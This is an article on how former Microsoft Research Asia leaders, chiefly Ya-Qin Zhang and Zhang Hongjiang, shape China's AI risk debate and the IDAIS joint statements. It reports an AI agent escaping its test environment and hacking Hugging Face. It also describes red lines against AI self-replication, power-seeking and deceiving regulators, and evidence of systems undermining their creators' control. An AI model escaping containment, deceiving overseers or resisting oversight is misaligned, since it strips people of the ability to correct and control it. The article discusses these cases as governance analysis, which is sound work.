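# Microsoft Research Asia alumni in China's AI safety and governance debate

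## Microsoft Research Asia and where its leaders went

Microsoft opened Microsoft Research Asia (MSRA), its basic research laboratory in Beijing, in November 1998. Over the next two decades, thousands of computer scientists worked or trained there. Some of its former leaders now take part in China's discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Ya-Qin Zhang, the laboratory's second director, later founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Zhang Hongjiang, one of the founding staff, became the first chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Harry Shum, the third director, worked on AI ethics as a Microsoft executive in the United States and then founded the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA) in Shenzhen. Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang have signed joint statements at the International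 Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists have met since October 2023.

These men's arguments are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to establish whether the Chinese state has acted on any of them. It also isn't obvious why former leaders of an American company's laboratory ended up in this debate.

In this debate, *AI ethics* means the study and management of harms such as bias, opacity and invasion of privacy in AI systems already in use. *AI safety* is the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including future systems much more capable than today's. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *Red lines* are things AI systems must never do or be built to do, whatever the benefit, such as copying themselves without human approval.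 The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so a Chinese text on "AI safety" may also cover cyberattacks or social stability.

### The laboratory

Microsoft (1998) announced the laboratory with a planned investment of about $80 million over six years and a staff of five, which it intended to expand to 100. Kai-Fu Lee, a speech recognition specialist, led it. The company promised to work closely with the Chinese government, and the minister of information industry, Wu Jichuan, endorsed the project. In *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet*, a magazine feature based on interviews with the founders, Wang (2016) counts 29 government officials and 18 members of China's scientific academies among the guests at the opening. A public relations firm had advised Lee to stress the $80 million when he invited officials. The laboratory was first called Microsoft Research China and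 became Microsoft Research Asia in 2001, according to a Microsoft chronology.

Lee tried to recruit Chinese scientists with reputations abroad, but many turned him down. They told him that someone from Taiwan could not know how poor research conditions were on the mainland. Ya-Qin Zhang, then 32 and running a laboratory at Sarnoff, a research company in New Jersey, agreed quickly, and the news unsettled his peers. Zhang Hongjiang, who was at Hewlett-Packard in California, had wondered whether the project was a political gift from Bill Gates to the Chinese government, but he dropped his doubts after Ya-Qin Zhang visited him at home. Shum already worked at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. By the end of 1999 nearly 20 scientists had moved back to China, and they supervised dozens of new PhDs from Chinese universities.

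The training was severe. Shum told Zhang Hongjiang that the recruits' doctoral theses made him want to cry because such excellent students wrote so badly. Senior staff took some papers through dozens of revisions. As director, Ya-Qin Zhang allowed publication only in the top five international conferences and journals, and he did not want his researchers chasing domestic prizes or election to the Chinese academies. He feared that the local habit of counting publications would lead them to do second-rate work. Wang reports that before 2000 Chinese scholars had published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society. In 2005 the laboratory placed nine at SIGGRAPH, the society's leading conference on computer graphics. Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists*, published in 2018 for the laboratory's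 twentieth anniversary, describes this as a record for a single institution.

Microsoft's funding helped the laboratory. Eric Chang, a senior director there, said in another Microsoft anniversary feature that the company paid for all of the research from its corporate budget, while professors he knew spent half their time on grant proposals. The laboratory also spent a fifth of its annual budget on university research, according to Microsoft's *Maturing Fast* (2003). By then it had 150 researchers and received 50 job applications a day. Ya-Qin Zhang, then managing director, drew audiences of more than 1,000 students to his talks at Chinese universities. Zhang Hongjiang was his assistant managing director. Lee had left for the American headquarters in 2000. Shum took over from Ya-Qin Zhang in 2004, and Hsiao-Wuen Hon, another speech scientist, succeeded him about three years later.

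Interns account for much of the laboratory's reach. Microsoft (2008) reported that the laboratory had 350 employees and as many interns at its tenth anniversary in 2008. Wang writes that it had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns by 2016, and counts over 500 former interns at large Chinese technology companies and over 100 teaching at leading universities. In 2018 Microsoft counted around 7,000 alumni of all kinds.

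Baining Guo, one of the laboratory's senior scientists, went further in the same twentieth-anniversary history, remarking that "some say" more than half of China's technology leaders came from there. Guo was repeating hearsay about his own employer, and the closest thing to a check gives a lower figure. Early in 2025 The Wire China, a business magazine, profiled 52 leading figures in Chinese AI and found that 16, just under a third, had worked for Microsoft in some capacity, in the United States or China. That is still a large share for one foreign employer. Hon's explanation is that in 1998 Microsoft may have been the only place in China doing truly original work, and that alternatives appeared about ten years later. Ambitious people who finished computer science doctorates in Beijing during that decade had good reason to apply.

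### Three careers

Ya-Qin Zhang entered university in 1978 at the age of 12 and received his doctorate from George Washington University in 1989. He worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2014, according to *Ya-Qin Zhang*, a profile by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans. In those years he ran the Beijing laboratory, chaired Microsoft China and built up the company's Asian research and development group. He then spent five years as president of Baidu, the Chinese search company, where he was responsible for cloud computing, autonomous driving and government relations. He has been dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) since 2020. The university's own profile, also titled *Ya-Qin Zhang*, lists him as a foreign member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

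Zhang Hongjiang left Microsoft three years before him, for much the same reason. Both men told Wang that their work there had less and less to do with China. Zhang Hongjiang had noticed that Chinese users chatted on Tencent's QQ and searched on Baidu, while he still used Microsoft's messenger. He earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Denmark and worked in Singapore, then at Hewlett-Packard. *Dr. HongJiang Zhang*, a biography from XPeng, the electric-car maker on whose board he sits, dates his time at Microsoft from April 1999 to October 2011. He was then chief executive of the software company Kingsoft until November 2016, and founded its cloud computing business. He chaired BAAI from December 2018 to July 2023. Singapore Conference on AI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* lists him as chairman of its academic advisory committee.

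He has remained involved in business throughout. *HongJiang ZHANG*, a profile from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, lists a directorship at the payments company Ant Group, an advisory post at the investment firm Carlyle and a partnership in a venture capital fund. He therefore talks about the risks of AI as someone with a stake in the industry. The profile also lists him as a visiting professor at AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute.

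Unlike the other two, who came to their institutes after years leading Chinese companies, Shum came almost directly from a top job at Microsoft. He earned a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 1996, joined Microsoft's research arm the same year and moved to Beijing in 1998. He returned to the United States to run development of the search engine Bing from 2007 to 2013, as Microsoft's *Harry Shum* records. When the company combined its AI products and research laboratories into a single AI and Research group in 2016, Shum led it. GeekWire reported in 2019 that he would leave the following February. He founded IDEA in Shenzhen in 2020, according to HTCZ (2023), a Shenzhen government site.

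Other alumni run companies and institutes that matter to Chinese AI. Lee went from Microsoft to Google, then founded the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, and now heads 01.AI, which builds openly available models. According to The Wire China, Jiang Daxin spent more than 16 years at the Beijing laboratory before he co-founded the model developer StepFun in 2023, and Wang Zhongyuan, the present director of BAAI, was once a researcher there. Li Hang worked at the laboratory from 2001 to 2012 and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in 2017. In *Hang Li's homepage*, he describes leading ByteDance teams whose subjects include responsible AI, but Tsinghua University's *Hang Li* lists him as chief scientist at AIR and puts ByteDance in the past tense, so he may have moved. If he has, AIR has at least three veterans of the laboratory. BAAI's first chairman was also a veteran of the laboratory,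 as is Wang.

### How scientists reach the Chinese state

None of these people makes policy. Scientists in China can try to influence it in several ways, most of which leave little public record.

Advisory posts are the most direct link to government. Min Wanli, a former Alibaba scientist, served on a committee that advised the Ministry of Science and Technology on AI strategy. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a national advisory body. While Ya-Qin Zhang was at Baidu, the Boao Forum for Asia, which runs a large annual conference in Hainan, China, described him as an adviser to several government agencies. It did not name the agencies, which makes it hard to check what he advised on.

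A scientist who leads a state-backed institute deals regularly with the officials who support it. The Wire China describes BAAI as both non-profit and state-controlled. IDEA organises its annual conference with the government of Futian, the Shenzhen district where it has its offices, and with the district's science bureau. Speakers at such events address officials, though mostly ones who have a budget for industry and no say over national safety rules.

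The rarest route is a private audience with top leaders. Gao Wen, who directs the government-funded Peng Cheng Laboratory, led a study session on AI in 2018 for Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. In 2021 he wrote an influential paper on the possibly catastrophic consequences of unchecked development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The session came three years before the paper, so it is not evidence that the Politburo heard this warning from him. The posts and forums above are likewise evidence of access, not of influence, which is much harder to document.

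### Does the laboratory explain their later role?

The laboratory may explain part of its leaders' later role in AI safety and governance. They worked in English, knew American researchers and had an international standing that few scientists in China could match in 2005. These advantages help when Chinese and Western scientists meet to agree on a text. The leaders also had experience dealing with officials. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* (2026) reports that Alain Crozier, who ran Microsoft's China business until 2021, described the company's relationship with the government as among the deepest of any technology firm. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former chairman of Microsoft China, presumably had a part in that relationship.

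The men, however, had most of these advantages before they arrived. Ya-Qin Zhang had an American doctorate and an international reputation, Shum had trained at Carnegie Mellon, and Zhang Hongjiang had worked in Silicon Valley. Lee sought out such people, so the laboratory largely selected for the language and the contacts rather than creating them. It probably did add seniority, a record of building an institution from nothing, and a circle of colleagues who still give each other posts. This is an inference from their biographies, and none of the three has offered this explanation in his accounts of the laboratory.

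The interviews date from 2016 and deal with careers in science and business. Zhang Hongjiang told Wang that his group could not have achieved what it did without China's rapid development over the previous 20 years. Ya-Qin Zhang compared China to a gravitational field that had pulled him back. Lee comes closest to describing a public role. He recalled a sense of mission to serve as a model of research quality for other institutions in China, and admitted to a certain elitism about it. Neither the interviews nor Microsoft's anniversary histories describe any early work on the dangers of AI at the laboratory, which studied speech, vision, graphics and similar subjects.

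Two comparisons weaken the case further. Gao Wen took his doctorates in Harbin and Tokyo, and his profile in The Wire China mentions no time at Microsoft, yet he briefed the Politburo and warned of catastrophe in print. Thousands of people went through the laboratory, and Microsoft and Wang record ordinary careers for them in companies and universities. The laboratory reasonably explains why these three men know one another and why people listen to them, but it explains little about why they chose to speak about AI risk, which their own arguments explain better.

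## What Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang say about AI risk

Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang both think AI could come to threaten human survival, and they want companies and governments to spend much more on preventing that. But they worry about different things. When Ya-Qin Zhang discusses the risk, he usually starts with what an AI system can reach, whether a screen, a car, a power grid or a human body. Zhang Hongjiang is most afraid that a capable system will do serious damage without anyone intending it.

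### Ya-Qin Zhang and the move into the physical world

AIR works with more than 20 large companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, often through joint laboratories, and many of its students intern at them. By June 2026, ten companies had spun out of it. They had raised about 15 billion yuan and had a combined valuation of about 150 billion yuan (more than $20 billion), according to the interview *对话张亚勤：AI不是泡沫，但AI公司有泡沫* ("AI is not a bubble, but AI companies have bubbles") (Hai, 2026). The professor behind a company usually keeps the academic post and receives shares in return for the technology, while someone with business experience runs the firm.

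Ya-Qin Zhang played down the valuation, telling Hai that such numbers mean little, that most of the companies still have to prove themselves, and that AIR's first job is research. A collection of his views that AIR published in 2024 lists AIR's research fields as robotics and driverless vehicles, connected devices that run small models, and medicine, including drug discovery. It also mentions recent progress in AIR's research on AI risk but doesn't describe any projects.

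Robots and medicine are also where he expects AI to become more dangerous. He has long sorted AI into digital, physical and biological intelligence, and he used these categories to explain its risks in March 2024 at the China Development Forum, an annual conference in Beijing, Yicai Global reported. He said most AI models still worked only in the virtual world, where the problems they cause are errors and false information. The risk rises, he said, when the same software controls robots and drones or connects to the human brain, and it rises again when economic, financial and military systems depend on AI. He considered the risk manageable at the time but expected it to grow quickly.

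In AIR's collection, the last category is instead existential risk, which Ya-Qin Zhang compares in scale to nuclear weapons and pandemics. The weakest part of his argument is that he does not explain how a model in a hospital or a bank would come to endanger everyone.

The earlier steps are more convincing. Physical errors such as car crashes can't be undone, whereas a reader can ignore a false sentence. There also seems to be some time left to prepare. Ya-Qin Zhang forecast in *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024) ("Some views on the development of AI") that AI would match people in handling information within five years, in the physical world within ten and in biology within 20. He told Hai in 2026 that general-purpose household robots might still be more than ten years away, partly because there is far less data about physical movement than internet text.

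But software can do physical harm without a robot, because computers already run hospitals and power grids. Ya-Qin Zhang and other scientists met in London in April 2026 and drafted a statement on this danger, which AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reprints. They expected attackers with very few resources to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and biological misuse to follow. If they are right, the most urgent danger comes from the digital systems Ya-Qin Zhang had placed at the bottom of the scale.

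Ya-Qin Zhang's *抓住人工智能大机遇* ("Seizing the great opportunity of AI", 2025), an editorial in a Chinese science journal, rates the risk that AI will help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials as "medium", up from "low". He gives no source for either rating. The editorial also warns of models that deceive people, escape constraints and resist human oversight, and of chain reactions set off by AI agents, which pursue goals on their own. He also thought the world's ability to manage such risks was weakening because regulation lagged behind the technology and geopolitics hindered cooperation. One of the editorial's five parts is about risk.

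### Labels, owners and a tenth of the money

Ya-Qin Zhang argues that regulation should not wait until the technology is finished, because by then it may be too late. He says the opposite view, that technology should come first and regulation later, is common among engineers. He would leave ordinary models largely alone and regulate the most capable ones, with limits on where companies may use them and tests of their safety and reliability. In 2024 he gave Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as an example.

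He also wants people to know when they are dealing with AI. He says companies should label its output as they label advertisements, and adds that labels on advertisements have become harder to see over the years. *China's AI Content Labeling Reflects Proactive Global Governance* (Chen and Cen, 2025) reports that in March 2025 China introduced a rule requiring labels on AI-generated content. The rule came a year after his proposal, but the timing alone is not evidence that he influenced it.

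Ya-Qin Zhang also proposes that every robot or software agent be treated as a subordinate with a legal person behind it, either a human being or a company. When the agent causes harm, investigators can then trace it to someone who has to answer for it. This would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but it would be much less useful against an agent that a criminal has built from freely available parts and runs under a false name. AIR's collection partly covers this gap by calling for compulsory registration of all systems above some level of capability, including copies of open-source ones, in a passage taken almost word for word from the first IDAIS statement of October 2023.

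His best-known proposal, made at the forum in March 2024, is that AI developers should put 10 percent of their funds into studying risk. In his paper that June, he called on companies, national foundations and research institutions to devote more than 10 percent of their investment in large models to this work. He wrote that the money should fund both research on regulation and technical work, such as developing models whose reasoning people can inspect.

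The tenth of "investment in large models" that Ya-Qin Zhang proposed at the forum is a much smaller share than he had asked for five months earlier. In October 2023, he and Zhang Hongjiang signed a statement, included in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), that calls on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budget on safety. It also calls on governments to fund independent research in at least the same proportion. Neither Ya-Qin Zhang's paper nor AIR's collection explains the lower figure. He may have thought that companies would accept it. The two shares also apply to different totals. "Investment in large models" could include chips and data centres, and a tenth of that might exceed a third of a narrow research budget.

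With a fixed share, spending on safety would grow along with spending on capabilities, and nobody would have to agree first on which risks are real. If every company had to pay, a careful company would not be at a disadvantage.

The rule cannot ensure good research. A company could reach 10 percent by relabelling work it does anyway, such as filtering illegal content, and its accounts would not show whether the researchers had found anything or whether managers had listened to them. The rule also gives nobody the power to hold back a model that fails its tests. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed measuring progress instead. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, his "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. Measuring progress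 would be more informative than measuring spending, but it requires an agreed unit of safety, whereas an auditor could at least check whether a company had spent 10 percent of its budget.

### Zhang Hongjiang and the Beijing academy

BAAI, Zhang Hongjiang's academy, mainly builds AI. Its Wudao project produced some of China's first large language models, and Jiang (2024) notes in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools* that several of the researchers went on to lead start-ups. At its conference in June 2026, the academy presented four AI agents. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* that one helps doctors read heart scans and another helps scientists with their research, from reading the literature to writing the paper.

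In May 2019, five months after Zhang Hongjiang became chairman, BAAI issued the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. The 15 short principles cover the research, use and governance of AI, and one encourages research on the risks of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Yi Zeng, a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who headed BAAI's centre for AI ethics and safety, led the drafting, so the principles are poor evidence of what Zhang Hongjiang himself thought in 2019.

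Zhang Hongjiang's own role was more visible at BAAI's conference in June 2023, where he put questions to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The conference included a forum on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and Altman said by video link that he hoped Chinese researchers would contribute to this work. In March 2024 BAAI helped to host the IDAIS meeting in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, a notice from the research organisation FAR.AI. But Logogram, who examined the views of Huang Tiejun, Zhang Hongjiang's successor as chairman, writes that BAAI "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research".

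In June 2024 Zhang Hongjiang gave the Financial Times an interview, *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), whose headline quotes him as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". Deception was one of the red lines he had signed in Beijing three months earlier. Taken literally, the demand is very hard to meet, because any system that writes persuasively and can guess what a reader believes is *able* to deceive. Developers can realistically aim only for systems that don't deceive, and they then have to find out whether they have succeeded.

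### The September 2026 interview

Zhang Hongjiang set out his views most fully in an interview at a conference in Singapore on 24 September 2026. Cheng (2026) published it in Chinese as *专访张宏江：全球对AI安全科研的经费投入远远不够* ("Interview with Zhang Hongjiang: Global funding for AI safety research is far from enough"). A shorter English version followed.

Zhang Hongjiang began with an incident from July 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke out of its closed environment during a test and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. He feared that AI had now crossed some of the red lines. He did not say which, but cyberattacks are the obvious candidate among the five he had signed. He found it important that nobody had designed the model to do harm, and the amount of damage mattered little to him.

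He distinguished three kinds of risk: bad people may misuse a model, its makers may build it for a malicious purpose, or a model built with good intentions may cause unexpected damage while carrying out a task. He called the last kind the most frightening, because the model can devise its own course of action without recognising the risks.

He did not give a reason for this ranking, but there is a good one. Police and intelligence services can look for people with bad intentions, but they have nobody to look for when the intentions are good, and the developer may learn of the problem only when something goes wrong. His account of the cause is less well supported. A break-out alone does not show whether the model failed to recognise the risk or recognised it and went ahead. Better knowledge of the risks would help only in the first case.

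He also took misuse seriously. He pointed out that open-weight models are easier to abuse than closed ones because anyone can download their parameters and easily retrain them. He expected agents with longer memories to bring greater risks.

He conceded that if one country stops, another will catch up, so it is no use relying on individual countries or companies to restrain themselves. He said governments must set up coordination and supervision across borders, and developers should put more effort into testing whether models are safe and reliable and less into extending what they can do. He considered it short-sighted to treat a technology with such consequences as a zero-sum contest. "National interests must yield in the face of risks to humanity's future survival," he said, in the wording of Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026).

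### How far the nuclear comparison goes

When Cheng asked about concrete measures, Zhang Hongjiang recalled the first IDAIS meeting, near Oxford in 2023, where a professor from the University of California, Berkeley, asked the participants what share of research spending on nuclear power stations goes to safety. Cheng guessed 95 percent. Zhang Hongjiang did not confirm the number but replied that such plants cannot be allowed to fail, and that one accident at Chernobyl had led to decades of disaster. Because the figure is a journalist's guess, it should not serve as a benchmark for AI budgets. The English version drops the number but states as fact that most research funding for nuclear power stations now goes to safety, which the Chinese text does not establish.

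He then explained why AI is harder to police. Nuclear tests and facilities leave physical traces that satellites and seismic instruments can detect, whereas an AI model is software. A few state institutions also carry out most nuclear testing, while many companies develop advanced AI and are racing one another for profit and market dominance.

The comparison takes its question about research money from nuclear power stations, where engineers know fairly well which accidents they have to prevent, and its point about detection from weapons tests, where states may be hiding something from one another. An AI developer may have to prevent accidents and detect concealment at once, and has no comparable list of accidents. Even a reliable figure for nuclear safety research would therefore be little help in choosing the right share for AI.

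Zhang Hongjiang also overstates how invisible AI is. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, and the 2023 statement he signed calls on governments to monitor them. Inspectors who find one still do not know what its computers are doing, but they know where to start looking. His point holds much better for a finished model, which anyone can copy once its developer releases it.

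Ya-Qin Zhang had made a starker comparison in 2023, when he said that every technology is like nuclear technology and that, given the choice, it might have been best "not to discover dangerous materials like uranium and radium". The English wording is in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). Wasil and Durgin, who wrote it, were looking for statements about extreme risk and print this one without its context, so it is hard to tell how much weight he put on it. His paper of the following year looks forward to artificial general intelligence within 15 to 20 years, so he was not proposing to give up AI. The analogy also undersells his own programme, because developers can shape a model's behaviour in training, whereas uranium can only be contained. His hope for what he calls "kind" AI depends on developers learning to do this well.

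Some Chinese scholars object to the analogy altogether. Su and Jia (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that it leads people to overlook how differently the two technologies work and affect the world, and to see AI through the Cold War, as a matter for two great powers. The first criticism largely doesn't apply to Zhang Hongjiang, who spent much of his answer on the differences. The second applies a little more. He mentions the many companies, but his worry that one country will catch up if another stops considers only two rivals, and leaves out countries that have no leading developers but would still bear the consequences.

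### Their stake in the industry

Both men warn about an industry from which they or their institutions benefit. Zhang Hongjiang is a partner at Source Code Capital, a venture capital firm, and in the same interview he repeated his view that there is no bubble in AI infrastructure. He argued that data centres are the foundation of the next digital age, and that investment in them is no larger a share of the economy than railway building was in the nineteenth century. The comparison is less reassuring than he makes it sound, because although railways transformed the economy, overinvestment in them helped cause the financial panic of 1873. Ya-Qin Zhang's interest is less direct. His 10 percent rule would fall most heavily on companies that train the largest models, while many of AIR's ventures do other things, and some of the money could go to institutes like his own.

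Ya-Qin Zhang answers the general objection by saying that scientists and companies must "simultaneously develop and govern". On this view, people who build AI are well placed to make it safe, and it is reasonable for them to do both. Zhang Hongjiang also wants both, but he gives more weight to safety and would put it above competition.

The Chinese government gives the same answer. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a state news agency commentary on a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping, calls for equal weight on development and safety and compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. A document on AI agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026 makes the same pairing in its title, as translated in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). Logogram notes that prominent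 people in China generally avoid contradicting the party's guidelines but have considerable freedom where top-level policy is still unsettled. So when either man repeats the government's position, it reveals little about what he believes.

Their more specific statements are better evidence of sincere concern, since people who only wanted to look responsible could have left them out. Zhang Hongjiang's warning about open-weight models is in tension with the work of the academy he founded, which gives its models away. Ya-Qin Zhang's registration rule would burden developers of open-source AI, which he expects to make up about 80 percent of the industry.

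However, neither man has shown how to reconcile the two aims when they conflict, for instance when a model is ready for sale but its safety tests are not finished. Ya-Qin Zhang wants governments to shut down any system that crosses a red line, but this settles only extreme cases. Zhang Hongjiang says safety should come first, but he relies on international supervision to ensure this, and governments have not yet built such a system.

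## The joint statements on AI risk and their effect on policy

Ya-Qin Zhang and Zhang Hongjiang have both used joint statements to ask governments to impose controls on AI. Since 2023, Ya-Qin Zhang has signed eight joint statements on AI risk and Zhang Hongjiang at least three, most of them at IDAIS meetings.

### How the dialogues work

Ya-Qin Zhang convened the first IDAIS meeting in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The Safe AI Forum, which takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the meetings with different local partners.

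Over two to four days, scientists and governance scholars discuss the risks, then draft and sign a consensus statement. In Beijing, Venice and Shanghai they also presented the text to officials or other policymakers. The statement binds no government or company. Its main advantage is that Chinese and Western scientists have already agreed on the wording, so governments on either side can't easily dismiss it as the other side's position.

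The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, from 18 to 20 October, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The participants released their statement on 31 October, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Besides compulsory registration and the one-third spending rule, the 19 signatories wanted independent auditors to examine frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. The Center for Human-Compatible AI reprints their warning that even AI systems aligned with human aims could destabilise existing institutions.

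The signatories also asked for red lines, but did not say what those should be. If a system crossed one, its operators would have to shut down the system and every copy of it immediately. That is feasible for a model on a company's own servers, but hardly for one that thousands of people have downloaded.

### The five red lines from Beijing

They did so at the next meeting, which BAAI co-hosted in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five, and the signatories expected to add more:

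- No system should be able to reproduce or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. The rule also covers building new systems that are at least as capable.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its power and influence.
- No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention.
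- No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it can or will cross any of the other lines.

The rule on deception protects the tests on which the other four rules depend, because a model that can hide its abilities from examiners could pass every test. It doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters a customer, so it is much narrower than Zhang Hongjiang's later demand that AI should never be able to deceive humans.

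The rules on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system from having certain abilities, even if it never uses them. This helps regulators, who can test for an ability before a model goes on sale, but it would also rule out useful systems. A model that finds holes in a bank's software so that the bank can repair them could probably exploit them too. By April 2026 the signatories in London wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. On a strict reading, developers had by then nearly broken the rule on cyberattacks, if they had not already done so, but words such as "serious", "unduly" and "substantially" also allow a much looser reading.

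To enforce the lines, the Beijing signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. An international audit would check each country's rules, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. This threat would work well against a small country hoping to attract unregulated developers, but less well against the United States or China, whose companies have enormous markets at home.

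### Venice and Shanghai

The signatories who met in Venice in September 2024 focused on how governments could trust one another's assurances. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) takes its title from the idea that every country benefits from safe AI, whoever pays for it. The signatories asked states to cooperate on safety research even while competing on AI capabilities.

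They proposed an international body that would bring together national safety authorities and prepare for emergencies. They also proposed early-warning thresholds, set below the red lines. A model under the threshold would need only limited testing. If a model crossed it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis that would convince scientists the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. Their third proposal was research into verification methods, including audits, software records and mechanisms built into AI chips. These methods would partly answer Zhang Hongjiang's complaint that AI leaves fewer traces than a nuclear test.

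The safety case is the most demanding of these ideas, and the signatories conceded that the science needed to control such advanced systems did not yet exist. Until it does, a regulator would have to either refuse every model above the threshold or approve safety arguments that nobody can really check.

The Shanghai meeting of 22 to 25 July 2025 dealt with deception. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the signatories pointed to evidence that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. In Beijing 16 months earlier, they had written about deception as something to prevent. They now called for compulsory safety evaluations, monitoring before and after release, and red lines that an international body could verify. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design,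 so developers would not have to add safeguards afterwards.

### London and the spread of cyberattacks

In April 2026 the scientists turned from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. They forecast that within a year "non-state actors", which include criminal gangs, terrorist groups and lone individuals, would gain some of the capabilities of states, even with few resources. The signatories argued that AI increases both the number of such people who can do harm and the amount of harm each can do. Frontier systems could already carry out attacks that once took specialists weeks. The signatories thought that some damage was now likely, but that urgent action could still keep it from becoming society-wide.

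Their central proposal, in the text that AIR reprints, is a legal compact between governments and developers. The two sides would agree on levels of cyber capability at which a developer must test a model before release and, if necessary, delay it. Defenders vetted by the developer would get the model first and use the delay to repair their systems. The signatories considered delay especially important for open-weight models, since nobody can take one back after release. They also wanted governments to protect critical infrastructure, share warnings across borders and pay to modernise old software.

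Early access is harder to arrange between rivals than within one country. A hospital in Chengdu needs protection from an American model as much as one in Chicago does, but an American company and the American government would both have to decide whether to trust the Chengdu hospital. The statement gives the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordination but does not settle the question of trust.

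The signatories thought there was slightly more time to act on biological risks. They asked developers to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, and governments to require screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They described data filtering as a temporary way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities.

The London statement's subject is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to agree on than loss of control. Both governments fear terrorists and criminals, whatever they think of more speculative risks. The signatories also made agreement easier by not asking states to limit their own cyberattacks. Near the end, they say that cyberattacks should serve as a warning of later dangers, including loss of control.

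### Who signed

Four Microsoft Research Asia alumni have signed at least one IDAIS statement. Wang Zhongyuan is the director of BAAI, and Li Hang signed as head of research at ByteDance. A dash in the table means the name is not on the published list of signatories.

| Meeting | Ya-Qin Zhang | Zhang Hongjiang | Wang Zhongyuan | Li Hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | signed | signed | – | – |
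| Beijing, March 2024 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Venice, September 2024 | signed | signed | signed | – |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | signed | – | – | – |
| London, April 2026 | signed | not confirmed | not confirmed | not confirmed |

One version of the Venice list omits Ya-Qin Zhang, but the organisers label him a signatory elsewhere. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that he signed the London statement. Harry Shum is not on the lists for the first four meetings. A missing name may mean only that someone was busy that week. Zhang Hongjiang was still invoking the red lines in September 2026, so his absence from the Shanghai list does not indicate that he had changed his mind.

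Outside IDAIS, Ya-Qin Zhang also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* in May 2023, a one-sentence declaration that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman and Bill Gates signed too, so he did not have to break with the industry. He went further as a co-author of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), along with Yao and the Tsinghua policy scholar Xue Lan. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

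In September 2025 he joined more than 300 prominent figures in signing the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers did not endorse particular lines, which made the call easier to sign but left the hardest part, choosing the lines, to negotiators. BAAI signed as an organisation, and its chairman, Huang Tiejun, signed as an individual.

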